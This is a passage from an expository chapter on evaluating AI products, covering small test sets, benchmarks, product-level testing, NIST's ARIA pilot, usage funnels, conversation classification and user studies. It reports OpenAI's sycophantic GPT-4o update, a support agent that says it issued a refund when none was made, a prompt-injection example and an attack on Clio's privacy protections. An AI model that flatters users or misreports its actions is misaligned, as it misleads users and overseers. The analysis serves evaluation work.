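For a team that can do little of this, the Playbook's minimum is a golden dataset of 30 to 50 items, two or three rubrics with at least one robust safety measure, a pass threshold for each, and a process for experts to review the replies. This is enough to catch a badly broken system but leaves a lot of uncertainty.

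### What fifty answers can show

If 40 of 50 replies pass, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, runs from about 67% to 89%. With n items, a pass rate p and z = 1.96, its formula is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With 40 passes out of 50, the confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 67% to 89%. With 24 passes out of 30, the smallest set the Playbook allows, it widens to between 63% and 90%.

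If a new prompt raises the score to 43 of 50, the new interval, 74% to 93%, overlaps heavily with the old one. Because both versions answered the same questions, it is better to compare only the replies whose result changed. If the new prompt fixed five replies and broke two, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 45% of the time. Even if it broke none, it would have to fix at least six to pass the usual 5% significance test. Reliably detecting a rise from 80% to 85% would take about 900 questions per version if each version answered a separate set.

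Even when all 50 replies pass a safety test, the interval extends down to 93%, so a system that gives unsafe advice one time in fifteen could plausibly have received the perfect score.

These intervals depend on the 50 questions being a random sample of what women ask, which golden datasets rarely are. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* lists test sets that don't reproduce real traffic as a common mistake, but a team may depart from real traffic on purpose. The hamel.dev guide recommends adding confirmed failures to the test set, and suggests that a 70% pass rate may be more informative than 100%. Adding failures makes the set better for finding faults but worse for estimating how often the adviser is right. A team that needs to do both should keep two sets, with a random sample of real questions for the estimate.

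### Humanity's First Exam and the meaning of reliability

Public benchmarks can be much larger and still leave doubt about what they measure. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 86% on a stricter measure meant to capture reliability.

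The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The stricter score estimates the chance that 16 answers, four to each variant, would all be correct. For a question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(c,4) counts the ways of choosing four from c. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions. A model that answers three variants correctly every time and gets the fourth wrong once has 23 of 24 answers right, or 96%, but its family score is 5/15, or 33%.

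The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of a perfect score mostly because it failed the same few questions every time. The word "reliability" suggests answers that change between tries, but Astra's rarely did. It had a 97.9% chance of answering a given question correctly at least once in four tries, and a 97.5% chance of answering correctly all four times. Its family score was lower, at 92.4%, because the questions it failed were scattered across families. Weaker models' answers did vary between tries. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the corresponding chances were 83.6% and 52.6%.

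If a model's answers to the same question vary, a product team may get better results by asking several times and taking the most common answer. Repetition won't help if the model misreads the same photograph every time, so the team would have to treat that problem differently.

The 86% also doesn't predict performance in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it during development. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so the total has little relevance to an adviser that handles only text. Individual human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right, but nobody asked them the same questions repeatedly, so the exam doesn't establish that people are more reliable. The results are strong evidence that a high average can hide repeated failures, but a team still has to find out which failures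 its own users would meet.

### The Remote Labor Index and the value of finished work

A benchmark made of paid work seems closer to social value. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, collected from people who had already completed them. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent received the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

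In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On the index's 230 private projects, 41.3% is 95 successes, with a Wilson interval of 35% to 48%, so sampling error can't explain the rise.

The index has better construct validity than most benchmarks if it is taken to measure the ability to produce acceptable freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they had evaluators judge the whole deliverable. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

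The main metric, "automation rate", is narrower than its name implies, because no client in the test decided whether to replace a freelancer and no freelancer lost or gained income. The rate is the percentage of projects completed acceptably, so a $50 job counts as much as a $10,000 one. A client who commissioned ten similar projects could expect about four acceptable results, but would have to inspect all ten to find them.

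The choice of projects also limits how well the index measures value. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves dealing with a client and work that takes time to evaluate, such as search engine optimisation, which succeeds only if more people later find the website. Excluding work that takes time to evaluate makes the benchmark practical, but it removes jobs whose worth depends on what happens after delivery. Even among the remaining projects, an architect's drawing can satisfy the client without making the building better to live in.

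### What a score can stand for

Benchmarks are still needed. An engineer can run 50 questions through the health adviser in minutes, with no risk to a patient, and repeat the test after every change. The engineer can also compare two candidate models on identical questions, whereas real users would ask each model different ones. The Agency Fund proposes running cheap scorers on every code change and LLM judges nightly, weekly or before a release. If a new translation tool cuts the adviser's score from 46 to 31 out of 50, the team can undo the change before any woman receives a bad translation.

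Catching that regression only requires assuming that replies midwives pass serve women better than replies midwives fail. For the score to measure social value, a rise in the score has to cause a predictable improvement in the health of the women who use the adviser, beyond what they would have had without the adviser.

The way the golden dataset is scored already makes this doubtful, because each of the 50 questions is worth two percentage points, however serious the problem it asks about. Better replies about diet and sleep could raise the score from 80% to 92% with little effect on anyone's health. Fixing the one reply about headaches and swollen hands would add only two points, but might save a life. It would help to weight questions by how often women ask them and how much harm a bad answer could do, but the score still wouldn't show whether women understand and follow the advice. This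 is why experiments such as ChatBench have people work with a model on benchmark questions.

### Whether more benchmarks would help

Adding more benchmarks may add little to the case for a model, because benchmark scores largely predict one another. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found this pattern in the public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Less than a quarter of the possible scores were available, and they hid some of these to test whether they could predict them from the rest. Their predictions were best when they described each model by two numbers, one for general capability and one that separates kinds of task. Five well-chosen benchmarks were enough to predict a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points.

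Their further finding that two factors explain over 90% of the variation among models is less certain than it sounds, because it comes from small subsets in which every model had a score on every benchmark, such as 42 models on four benchmarks or six models on 13. The full collection also ranges from tiny models to the most capable ones. Almost any test will correctly rank models that differ this much, so the benchmarks look more alike than they would to a team choosing among three leading models.

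An error of about four points can matter to that team. On Humanity's First Exam, only 2.2 points separated the first and fifth models on single tries, but the gap on the family score was 11.9 points. Rankings can also reverse between benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on that exam's family score, 83% to 74%, though their intervals overlapped. On the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic reports about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, roughly half Fable 5.2's score.

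Running a predictable benchmark can still reveal where a model fails or whether it has seen the test questions before, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not call it unnecessary. But if a new benchmark mostly measures the general capability factor, a good result on it adds little independent evidence for a product. A model that writes poor Swahili could still score high on ten correlated benchmarks. The health team would learn more from 200 real messages that its midwives have marked, and still more from finding out what the women who sent them did next.

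## Testing the whole product and measuring its use

The midwives who marked the health adviser's replies judged only the AI system's output. The deployed adviser also has a connection to the clinic's booking system, a rule about which messages go to a nurse, and thousands of users who can write anything. Any of these can cause failures that were absent from the test set or prevent failures that appeared in it.

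Suppose, with invented numbers, that the foundation model misses 4% of the warning signs in English test messages. In the product, a translation tool first turns each woman's message into English, and it garbles the symptom 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 messages that describe a warning sign, the translation garbles 50, and the model misses 4% of the other 950, which is 38. The product therefore misses 88, or 8.8%, more than twice the model's rate. The team then adds a filter that searches the original message for dangerous symptoms and alerts a nurse. If the filter catches three-quarters of the 88, only 22 get through, or 2.2%. The product's failure rate changes with the components around the model, even though the model itself stays the same.

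*The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) argues that a product can share its model's tendency to fail in a certain way but fail at a different rate than the model did in testing. The three work at Microsoft, and their paper draws on experience and twelve imagined products, not a study of real incidents. To argue that evidence from one configuration applies to another, a team lists which components match and which have changed, explains how each change could affect the result, and decides in advance which later changes would require a new test.

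One of their examples is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or email that the model will read. Evidence about how a model handles such attacks does not establish that an office assistant built on it will protect confidential information once it can search company files and send email. The assistant could also be safer than the model, if its permissions prevent it from opening the files the attacker wants.

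For the health adviser, part of the English result probably transfers. If the model overlooks swelling when a woman describes it vaguely, it will probably do so after translation too, so vague messages like these belong in the product's tests. The 4% rate does not transfer, so the team has to measure it again.

### Checking what happened

Products that take actions are also difficult to evaluate because a convincing reply can accompany an action that failed. A customer-support agent may write that it has issued a refund when no money has moved. Palia and colleagues distinguish the model's statement, its request to the payment tool, the tool's response, the resulting change in the account, and the judgement that the agent had authority to make that change. Only the account shows whether the customer got the money, and a completed refund is still a failure if it went to the wrong person or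 broke the company's policy.

Some benchmarks already check consequences in this way. SWE-bench, which sets coding problems, runs tests on the modified software. τ-bench, which simulates customer service, compares the final state of a database with the correct state. A product team has to build equivalent checks for its own tools, which can require test copies of those tools, snapshots of the data and permission rules.

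If the health adviser tells a woman she has an appointment at ten on Tuesday, an evaluator who reads only the conversation would pass the reply, even if the booking was never made. Someone has to open the clinic's diary and check the name, the time and whether she had agreed to the booking. A nonprofit that can't afford an automated check could compare fifty bookings with the diary by hand.

### Finding a failure and estimating how often it happens

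One confirmed failure proves that the failure is possible, which is sometimes all a team needs to know. Palia and colleagues give the example of a model that provides usable help with building a chemical weapon. One verified instance may justify restricting access, whatever the rate. But if red-teamers make the health adviser fail in 30 of 100 attempts, that doesn't mean it fails 30% of users. A more skilled or patient group would have found more failures.

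Estimating frequency requires a random sample of the interactions the product will actually have. Suppose the team draws 1,000 and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 1,000 clean results is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.30%

A product with a failure rate above 0.30% would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such test runs. At 0.30%, a service with 16 million interactions, the number reported for FarmerChat, would have about 48,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but the test results can't rule out 48,000. For large samples the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of tests, so lowering it to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. That bound would still allow 160 failures in 16 million interactions.

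If the tests aren't representative, the formula still gives a bound of 0.30%, but that bound doesn't apply to the product's users. For example, all 1,000 test messages might be in English, while a fifth of real messages mix two languages. If the adviser fails on 5% of the mixed-language messages, its overall failure rate is at least 1%, or 160,000 failures in 16 million interactions. Another 10,000 English tests would lower the bound but wouldn't detect any of the mixed-language failures.

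The 0.3% bound can also be wrong for less obvious reasons. If the 1,000 messages come from 100 women, and the adviser tends to get either all or none of a woman's messages right, the sample is closer to 100 independent tests, and the bound rises to about 3%. If reviewers notice only half of the failures they read, the bound doubles to 0.6%. Before launch, the team has no real interactions to sample, so it has to argue that its test messages resemble future ones. Launching first to a small group of real users is usually more convincing than that argument.

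### One configuration, one claim, one decision

Palia and colleagues propose a written record that connects one version of a product and one limited claim to one decision. They call it the Transparency and Decision-Relevance Record. Their full template has thirteen categories, but a short version for the health adviser might look like this:

| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Version 12, with the current model, translation tool and nurse filter |
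| Claim | In the capital, the adviser fails to refer fewer than 1 in 200 women who describe a warning sign |
| Evidence | No missed referrals among 1,000 such women, drawn at random from a trial run in the capital's clinics |
| Not established | The rate in rural districts, where women write in other languages |
| Decision | Open the service in the capital only |
| Test again when | The model, translation tool or filter changes |

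The evidence supports this claim because the upper bound of 0.30% is below 0.5%. It would not support a claim of less than 1 in 1,000, or a national launch. Reviewers can also classify evidence as partially supporting, not supporting, contradicting or indeterminate. The record includes the name of the person who accepts the remaining uncertainty.

Palia and colleagues admit that teams could fill in such a record as a formality, and that nobody has yet shown that it changes decisions. Completing a thirteen-part form for every claim would also burden a nonprofit with two engineers. The row for what the evidence does not establish seems the most valuable, because that is what an enthusiastic team is most likely to leave out of a report.

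### NIST's three kinds of test

Evaluators can get closer to real use before launch by recruiting people to use the product. NIST did this in the pilot of ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications.

*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes harmless tasks that stand in for more serious ones. A chatbot must discuss a television series without revealing later episodes, as a proxy for withholding dangerous information. A meal planner must respect allergies and diets, as a proxy for serving different groups of people equally well. A travel planner called Pathfinder serves as a test of whether an application states falsehoods with confidence.

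Every application went through three kinds of test. Model testing used a short script to check that the application and its safeguards worked as claimed. The meal planner's script had eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. In red teaming, people tried to break the safeguards. In field testing, people chose their own meal, trip or series, chatted until they had what they needed, and then filled in a questionnaire.

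Seven annotators judged 508 dialogues. In 111 of 964 risk assessments, the annotator could not determine whether the application had violated a guardrail. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest risk).

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV chatbot | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
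| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Field testing under ordinary use found more risk than scripted testing in the travel planner and the TV chatbot, but less than half as much in the meal planner.

Part of the difference comes from how NIST built the scores. Model-testing scores use only the annotators' judgements, while field-testing scores average these with users' ratings. Annotators also answered extra questions about the field dialogues. A fairer comparison uses only the five items that annotators scored in both settings, such as response quality and guardrail violations. On these items, average risk rises from 0.72 to 2.13 for the travel planner and from 2.29 to 2.88 for the TV chatbot, and falls from 6.30 to 2.84 for the meal planner. The reversal remains, although the TV chatbot's gap becomes small.

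*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed faults that annotators caught, the application may handle scripted single prompts badly, or the script may not reflect how people plan meals. Missed faults can't be the whole explanation, because the annotators also found less risk in the field dialogues. The scores don't distinguish between the other two reasons.

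These results come from small samples, including just 19 field testers, and the scores have no uncertainty estimates. NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task, so the table can't show that the TV chatbot is riskier in use than the meal planner. The overall scores also have limited value, because each is just the highest of an application's three results. The meal planner's overall 6.30, for example, comes entirely from the hamburger script.

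Even with those limits, the reversal is a reason not to lower scripted results by a standard amount, as if real use were always somewhat worse. Field testing also does not measure consequences. NIST asked people how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but did not find out whether anyone with an allergy ate it. In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of this style of evaluation for others to use.

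### The user funnel

Field testers use a product because someone asked them to, so after launch a team has to find out whether other people use it. According to the Center for Global Development, the Playbook's minimum is to record events automatically and calculate two metrics, activation (a person has used the product once) and retention (the person uses it repeatedly). The team then talks to users, looks for improvements and tries them in an A/B test.

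These metrics track two stages of the user funnel, which The Agency Fund advises teams to build backwards from the outcome they want. For each stage they define what the programme does, what the user must do, how to measure it, the target, the cost and who is responsible. An invented funnel for the health adviser shows how the numbers behave:

| Stage | Women | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
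| Received the number at a clinic | 10,000 | |
| Completed registration | 6,000 | 60% |
| Asked a first question (activated) | 4,500 | 75% |
| Asked a question in each of four weeks (retained) | 1,575 | 35% |

The team could truthfully report retention of 35%, or say that about 16% of the women it reached became regular users. The second figure is more relevant to a ministry that wants to reach every pregnant woman. Both figures depend on the team being able to tell users apart. If two sisters share a phone, the log may count two occasional users as one regular user.

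The funnel shows where people leave but not why. Women who stop after registering may find the service confusing, distrust it, or have no question that week. Usage metrics can also be ambiguous. The Agency Fund lists rewrites, where a user rephrases a message, as a measure of engagement, but a woman may rephrase her question because the first answer was useless.

An A/B test can answer some of these questions if the team counts everyone it assigned to each group. Suppose it randomly assigns 1,000 women to the old registration form and 1,000 to a shorter one. With the old form, 600 register and 158 become regular users. With the new form, 700 register and 172 become regular users. Retention among registered women is lower with the new form (25% versus 26%), so a manager who looks only at that rate would reject it, even though it produced more regular users. The comparison should include all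 1,000 women in each group because the form affects who registers. With groups this small, though, a difference of 14 regular users could easily be chance.

### Whether continued use shows benefit

Technology companies typically stop after the first two levels, The Agency Fund observes, on the assumption that engagement predicts success. A reasonable argument lies behind this assumption:

1. People are free to stop using the product, and stopping costs them little.
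2. People who are free to stop carry on only if the product gives them something they want.
3. They can tell whether it does.
4. What they want is the outcome of interest, or leads to it.
5. They would have got less from whatever they would otherwise have used.

If all five premises hold, people who keep using a product are better off for it.

The first premise fails when a school requires its students to use a tutor, or when someone would lose months of saved conversations by leaving. A defender of the argument can accept this and exclude such users, and the argument would still apply to many consumer apps.

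Attachment, like habit and reminders, gives further reason to doubt the second premise. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families had. Messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship between person and chatbot tended to precede much longer conversations. Cases chosen because of harm can't show how common this pattern is, but they do show that long conversations can accompany serious harm, so a team can't treat length alone as a sign of benefit. The defender might reply that these people wanted companionship and got it, but the argument would then depend more on the fourth premise.

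Whether users can judge a product's benefit depends on the kind of benefit. A traveller can tell at once whether a translated sentence worked by whether the shopkeeper understands it. A pregnant woman can't easily tell whether reassurance about her headache was correct. A student who can follow a clear solution can't always tell whether they could produce one themselves. People learn from experience, so the third premise is more plausible when results arrive quickly and have one obvious cause.

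The fourth premise is most likely to fail for learning and health products. A student who wants to finish homework quickly may return every evening to a tutor that makes this possible, even if the student learns little. The Center for Global Development gives the example of a person with an unhealthy diet who talks to a chatbot every day without changing what they eat. The objection that evaluators shouldn't overrule what people want for themselves is strong for a game or a music app, but weaker for a nonprofit that raised its money by promising that children would learn mathematics.

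The last premise is about what users would have done without the product, which usage logs do not show. A woman who messages the adviser weekly might otherwise have phoned a nurse. Her choice suggests that she prefers the adviser, but perhaps only because it is available at midnight.

Continued use is weaker evidence of benefit when more people keep using a product that doesn't help them. Suppose 60% of the students whom a tutor helps are still using it in week four, along with 45% of those it doesn't help. If a student initially had a 50% chance of benefiting, learning that they are still using the tutor raises that chance to only 57%, because the odds increase by a factor of 60/45. This is a small increase, given how prominent continued use often is on product teams' dashboards. Continued use is much better evidence that the translation app helps, because people it doesn't help soon notice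 and stop using it.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI has described how favourable tests and user approval led it to release a worse product. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and started withdrawing the update on 28 April.

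OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it launched the new version of its model. Offline evaluations, which run a model on stored datasets, "generally looked good", including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI's A/B tests, which track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use, suggested that the few users who received the new version liked it. However, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable results from the offline evaluations and A/B tests, and it chose to launch.

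The A/B test was not fully independent of the model's training. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. A model trained partly to earn approval would do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its advice had improved. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first post on the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged focusing too much on short-term feedback.

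Here too, results for individual changes didn't carry over to their combination. The update included several changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

The case shows that people can prefer a version that its own developer considers unacceptable within days. It doesn't show how much damage a sycophantic model does, because OpenAI gives no figures from the A/B test and no measurement of harm to users. Afterwards OpenAI began adding a sycophancy evaluation to its release process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. The new evaluation should catch the same fault next time, but testers' impressions remain useful for faults that nobody has thought to measure.

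### Counting uses and harms in real conversations

OpenAI noticed the problem within days because it could see how people were using the product. Conversations are the richest record of how people use a chatbot, but they also contain many medical, financial and romantic secrets. Companies therefore have a language model read a sample of conversations and assign each one to a category. Staff see totals or descriptions of groups of similar conversations.

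Classifying samples of conversations works reasonably well for measuring common uses. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations and found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of all usage. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026, updated in October) continues such estimates but covers only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT through an employer's account, so they probably understate the share of total use that is for work.

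*Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system, which also looks for patterns that nobody specified in advance. The system has uncovered groups of accounts that were generating spam together. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) tests an attack that tries to get past Clio's privacy protections and extract private information, such as a person's medical history, from its output.

Rare harms are much harder to count than common uses. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used Clio's methods to look for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's picture of reality, value judgements or actions. It sampled 1,499,397 interactions from 12 to 19 December 2025. Screening kept 110,233 (7.35%), and automated classifiers processed the transcripts without anyone reading the raw text.

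Classification error can be very large even with 1.5 million interactions, where sampling error is tiny. Suppose a harmful pattern occurs in 1 interaction in 1,000, and a classifier catches 80% of those cases but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Among 1.5 million interactions, it would correctly flag 1,200 and wrongly flag about 7,500. The flagged rate would be almost six times the true rate, and 86% of the flags would be false.

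Researchers who know a classifier's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, (0.58% − 0.50%) / (80% − 0.50%) gives the correct 0.1%. But if the researchers believe the false-alarm rate is 0.4% when it is really 0.5%, the corrected estimate becomes 0.23%, more than double the truth, and a larger sample would not fix this error.

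The design of *Who's in Charge?* could introduce other errors. The screening step may discard harmful conversations, which then never reach the later classifiers. Its sample comes from a week in mid-December, which may not resemble the rest of the year. The study developed its categories by having a language model summarise conversations from Claude's thumbs-feedback data, and people who leave ratings may have different problems from those who don't. The classifiers assess the potential for distortion, since a transcript rarely shows what the person went on to believe or do.

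*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) treats similar data more cautiously. It ran detectors for psychological risk factors on 10,066 chatbot replies from randomly sampled English conversations, but reports the flag rates only as descriptive statistics. It had no human labels for a representative sample of all responses, so it could not estimate how many cases the detectors missed or how common the risks are in the population.

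Obtaining those labels means asking some users for permission to read their conversations, including ones the classifier did not flag. This biases the sample, because people with the most to hide are likely to refuse. Reviewers would also have to read many conversations to estimate how often the classifier misses harm. In the invented example, it missed 300 harmful conversations out of 1.5 million. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged conversations and found none harmful, the upper bound of 0.30% would still correspond to about 4,500 missed harmful conversations.

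## What people achieve with the product, and afterwards without it

Chat logs show what users typed and what the product replied, but rarely whether users ended up with the right answer or could find it alone the next day. To learn that, evaluators have to give people tasks and score the people's work. Suppose they do this for the homework tutor, using percentage problems, with these invented results:

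| Who does the problems | Correct |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 95% |
| Students alone, in September, before they have the tutor | 40% |
| Students with the tutor, in November | 75% |
| The same students in November, with the tutor closed | 50% |

The 95% is a model-level metric. The 75% depends on what students ask the tutor and how they use its replies. Only the 50% measures how students perform without the tutor.

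### Help in the moment and lasting change

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define utility as the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal because they used an AI system. They treat ability as a vector, which is a list of separate measures. For a person u with goal G, in setting D at time t, the definition is:

C(u, G, D, t) = (I₁, I₂, …, I_K)

U = C_after − C_before

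Each I is an indicator, such as accuracy, retention or knowing when to doubt an answer. The "before" term can be the person's ability before they used the system or their unassisted ability at the same time t, and the choice changes what the difference measures. In November, students solve 75% of problems with the tutor and 50% without it, so the tutor raises their score by 25 points while they use it. Their unassisted score has also risen from 40% to 50% since September, a lasting change of 10 points. An evaluator who subtracts September's 40% from November's 75% gets 35 points, which combines both effects.

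Mondal and Bhardwaj call utility a counterfactual change, but neither baseline is quite a counterfactual. Suppose similar students who never had the tutor score 55% in November. The tutor's users score 50% without it, so it has reduced their unassisted ability by 5 points, even though their own scores rose. This loss also makes the tutor's help look larger, because the users' 75% with the tutor is 25 points above their own unassisted score but only 20 above the comparison students' score. An evaluation without a comparison group could therefore count people's dependence on a product as a benefit.

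Keeping the indicators in a vector matters when they move in different directions. If students gain 10 points in accuracy but lose 15 in spotting their own mistakes, equal weights give a utility of −2.5, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give +5. Mondal and Bhardwaj allow such totals for reporting a decision but keep them out of the definition, because a total can hide a loss in one indicator.

The SCU-GenEval framework has four stages. Evaluators list the people affected and their goals, choose indicators for each goal, describe how the product might change those indicators, and then measure the changes over time and for each group. In a hypothetical example, a company decides whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant that scores 89% on a benchmark and closes tickets 32% faster. The framework separates senior, junior and security engineers, managers and end users, because a tool that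 speeds up a senior engineer might stop a junior one from learning.

Mondal and Bhardwaj base the framework on 28 deployment cases in which benchmark results did not match how useful the system was. They attribute the failures to measuring the wrong thing, measuring too soon, and relying on averages that hide the people the system serves badly. Because all the cases are failures, they show how the mismatch can arise but not how common it is.

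### How much of a model's accuracy reaches its users

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how accurately the AI alone, people alone and people with the AI answered the same 396 questions. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and covered conceptual physics, moral scenarios and three levels of mathematics. Participants recruited online each answered three questions alone and nine with an unnamed chatbot, which ran on either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. A randomly chosen half had to try each of those nine questions themselves before using the chatbot. Everyone earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. The full dataset, including pilots, contains 7,336 conversations; the main analysis uses the 650 participants in the final study.

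Evaluators usually run MMLU by making the model reply with a single letter. These scores differed from the accuracy of people using the same model by 21 percentage points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the model answer freely and then extracted its choice, the average difference fell to 10 points. About half of the discrepancy therefore came from the test's format, which benchmark designers can fix without recruiting participants.

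The difference between the models was also larger on the benchmark than when people used them. GPT-4o's free-text accuracy was 25 points higher than Llama's. The gap was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who tried the question first. A nonprofit choosing between an expensive model and a small one that runs on a phone might decide differently if it saw a 5-point gap instead of a 25-point gap.

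Across individual questions, the AI's accuracy and its users' accuracy had a correlation of about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would have been 0.88 to 0.94 if the two accuracies had differed only through sampling error, so noise alone does not explain the low figure. The AI's accuracy correlated even less, at about 0.26, with how much people improved on a question. Their conclusion that AI-alone accuracy "fails to predict" user accuracy is fair for single questions but too strong for choosing between models, since people did better with the better model.

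Users essentially copied the question, received an answer and submitted it, as a benchmark assumes, in only 34% of the conversations. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user answered wrongly although GPT-4o, tested alone, had answered the question correctly 50 times out of 50. In 36% of these, GPT-4o gave the right answer but the user did not submit it. In the other 64%, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had asked a related but vaguer question, for instance by leaving out a number.

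Some users also reached the right answer on questions that a model almost always got wrong alone, by asking differently or noticing a mistake in its reasoning. With Llama, users and the AI together were more accurate than the AI alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. With GPT-4o, they were more accurate on 15% and less accurate on 57%, since a stronger model leaves fewer mistakes to correct.

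Among participants who answered first by themselves, the chatbot helped them correct 54% of their wrong answers, while 10% of their right answers became wrong. If those rates applied to everyone, a person with unassisted accuracy p would have this accuracy with the chatbot:

0.90p + 0.54(1 − p)

This is greater than p only when p is below about 84%. Someone who would get half the questions right could expect to reach 72%, while someone who would get 95% right would fall to about 88%. Strong users probably reject bad suggestions more often than weak ones, so the true threshold is likely higher. Still, the difference between weak and strong users is a reason to report results separately for experts and beginners.

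The participants answered someone else's multiple-choice questions for small sums, and both models are now far behind the best available. The figures are therefore weak evidence about today's products. A newer chatbot may be better at noticing that a question lacks a number, although people can still leave one out whichever chatbot they use.

### When the question is about one's own health

A medical problem is harder to pass on than a multiple-choice question, because patients have to decide which facts matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being ill, using written scenarios. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a reader should consider.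 Participants chose a response and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, and collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024.

The models alone, given the full scenario, named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

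Most people in the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site, often the National Health Service's. They therefore had help, unlike the ChatBench participants who worked "alone". The trial shows that these chatbots were no better than the help people in Britain already had, but it did not test whether they are better than no help. The result might differ where reliable health websites are scarce or not in a language people can read.

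The transcripts show where participants' accuracy in naming relevant conditions was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when they saw the whole scenario. Those 26 points were lost while people described their symptoms and the models interpreted them. At least 34 more points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 39% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

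Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

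Bean and colleagues then checked whether a standard benchmark would have revealed the problem. They selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users answered that scenario correctly. Exam questions supply the relevant facts, so they don't test how well users describe symptoms or choose among the model's suggestions.

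Written scenarios lack the fear and physical sensations of real illness, which could make people either more careful or less clear. The models are also two years old. A current chatbot might address both losses by asking for the missing symptom and giving one firm recommendation, but a higher exam score would be poor evidence that it does.

### Practice with AI and performance without it

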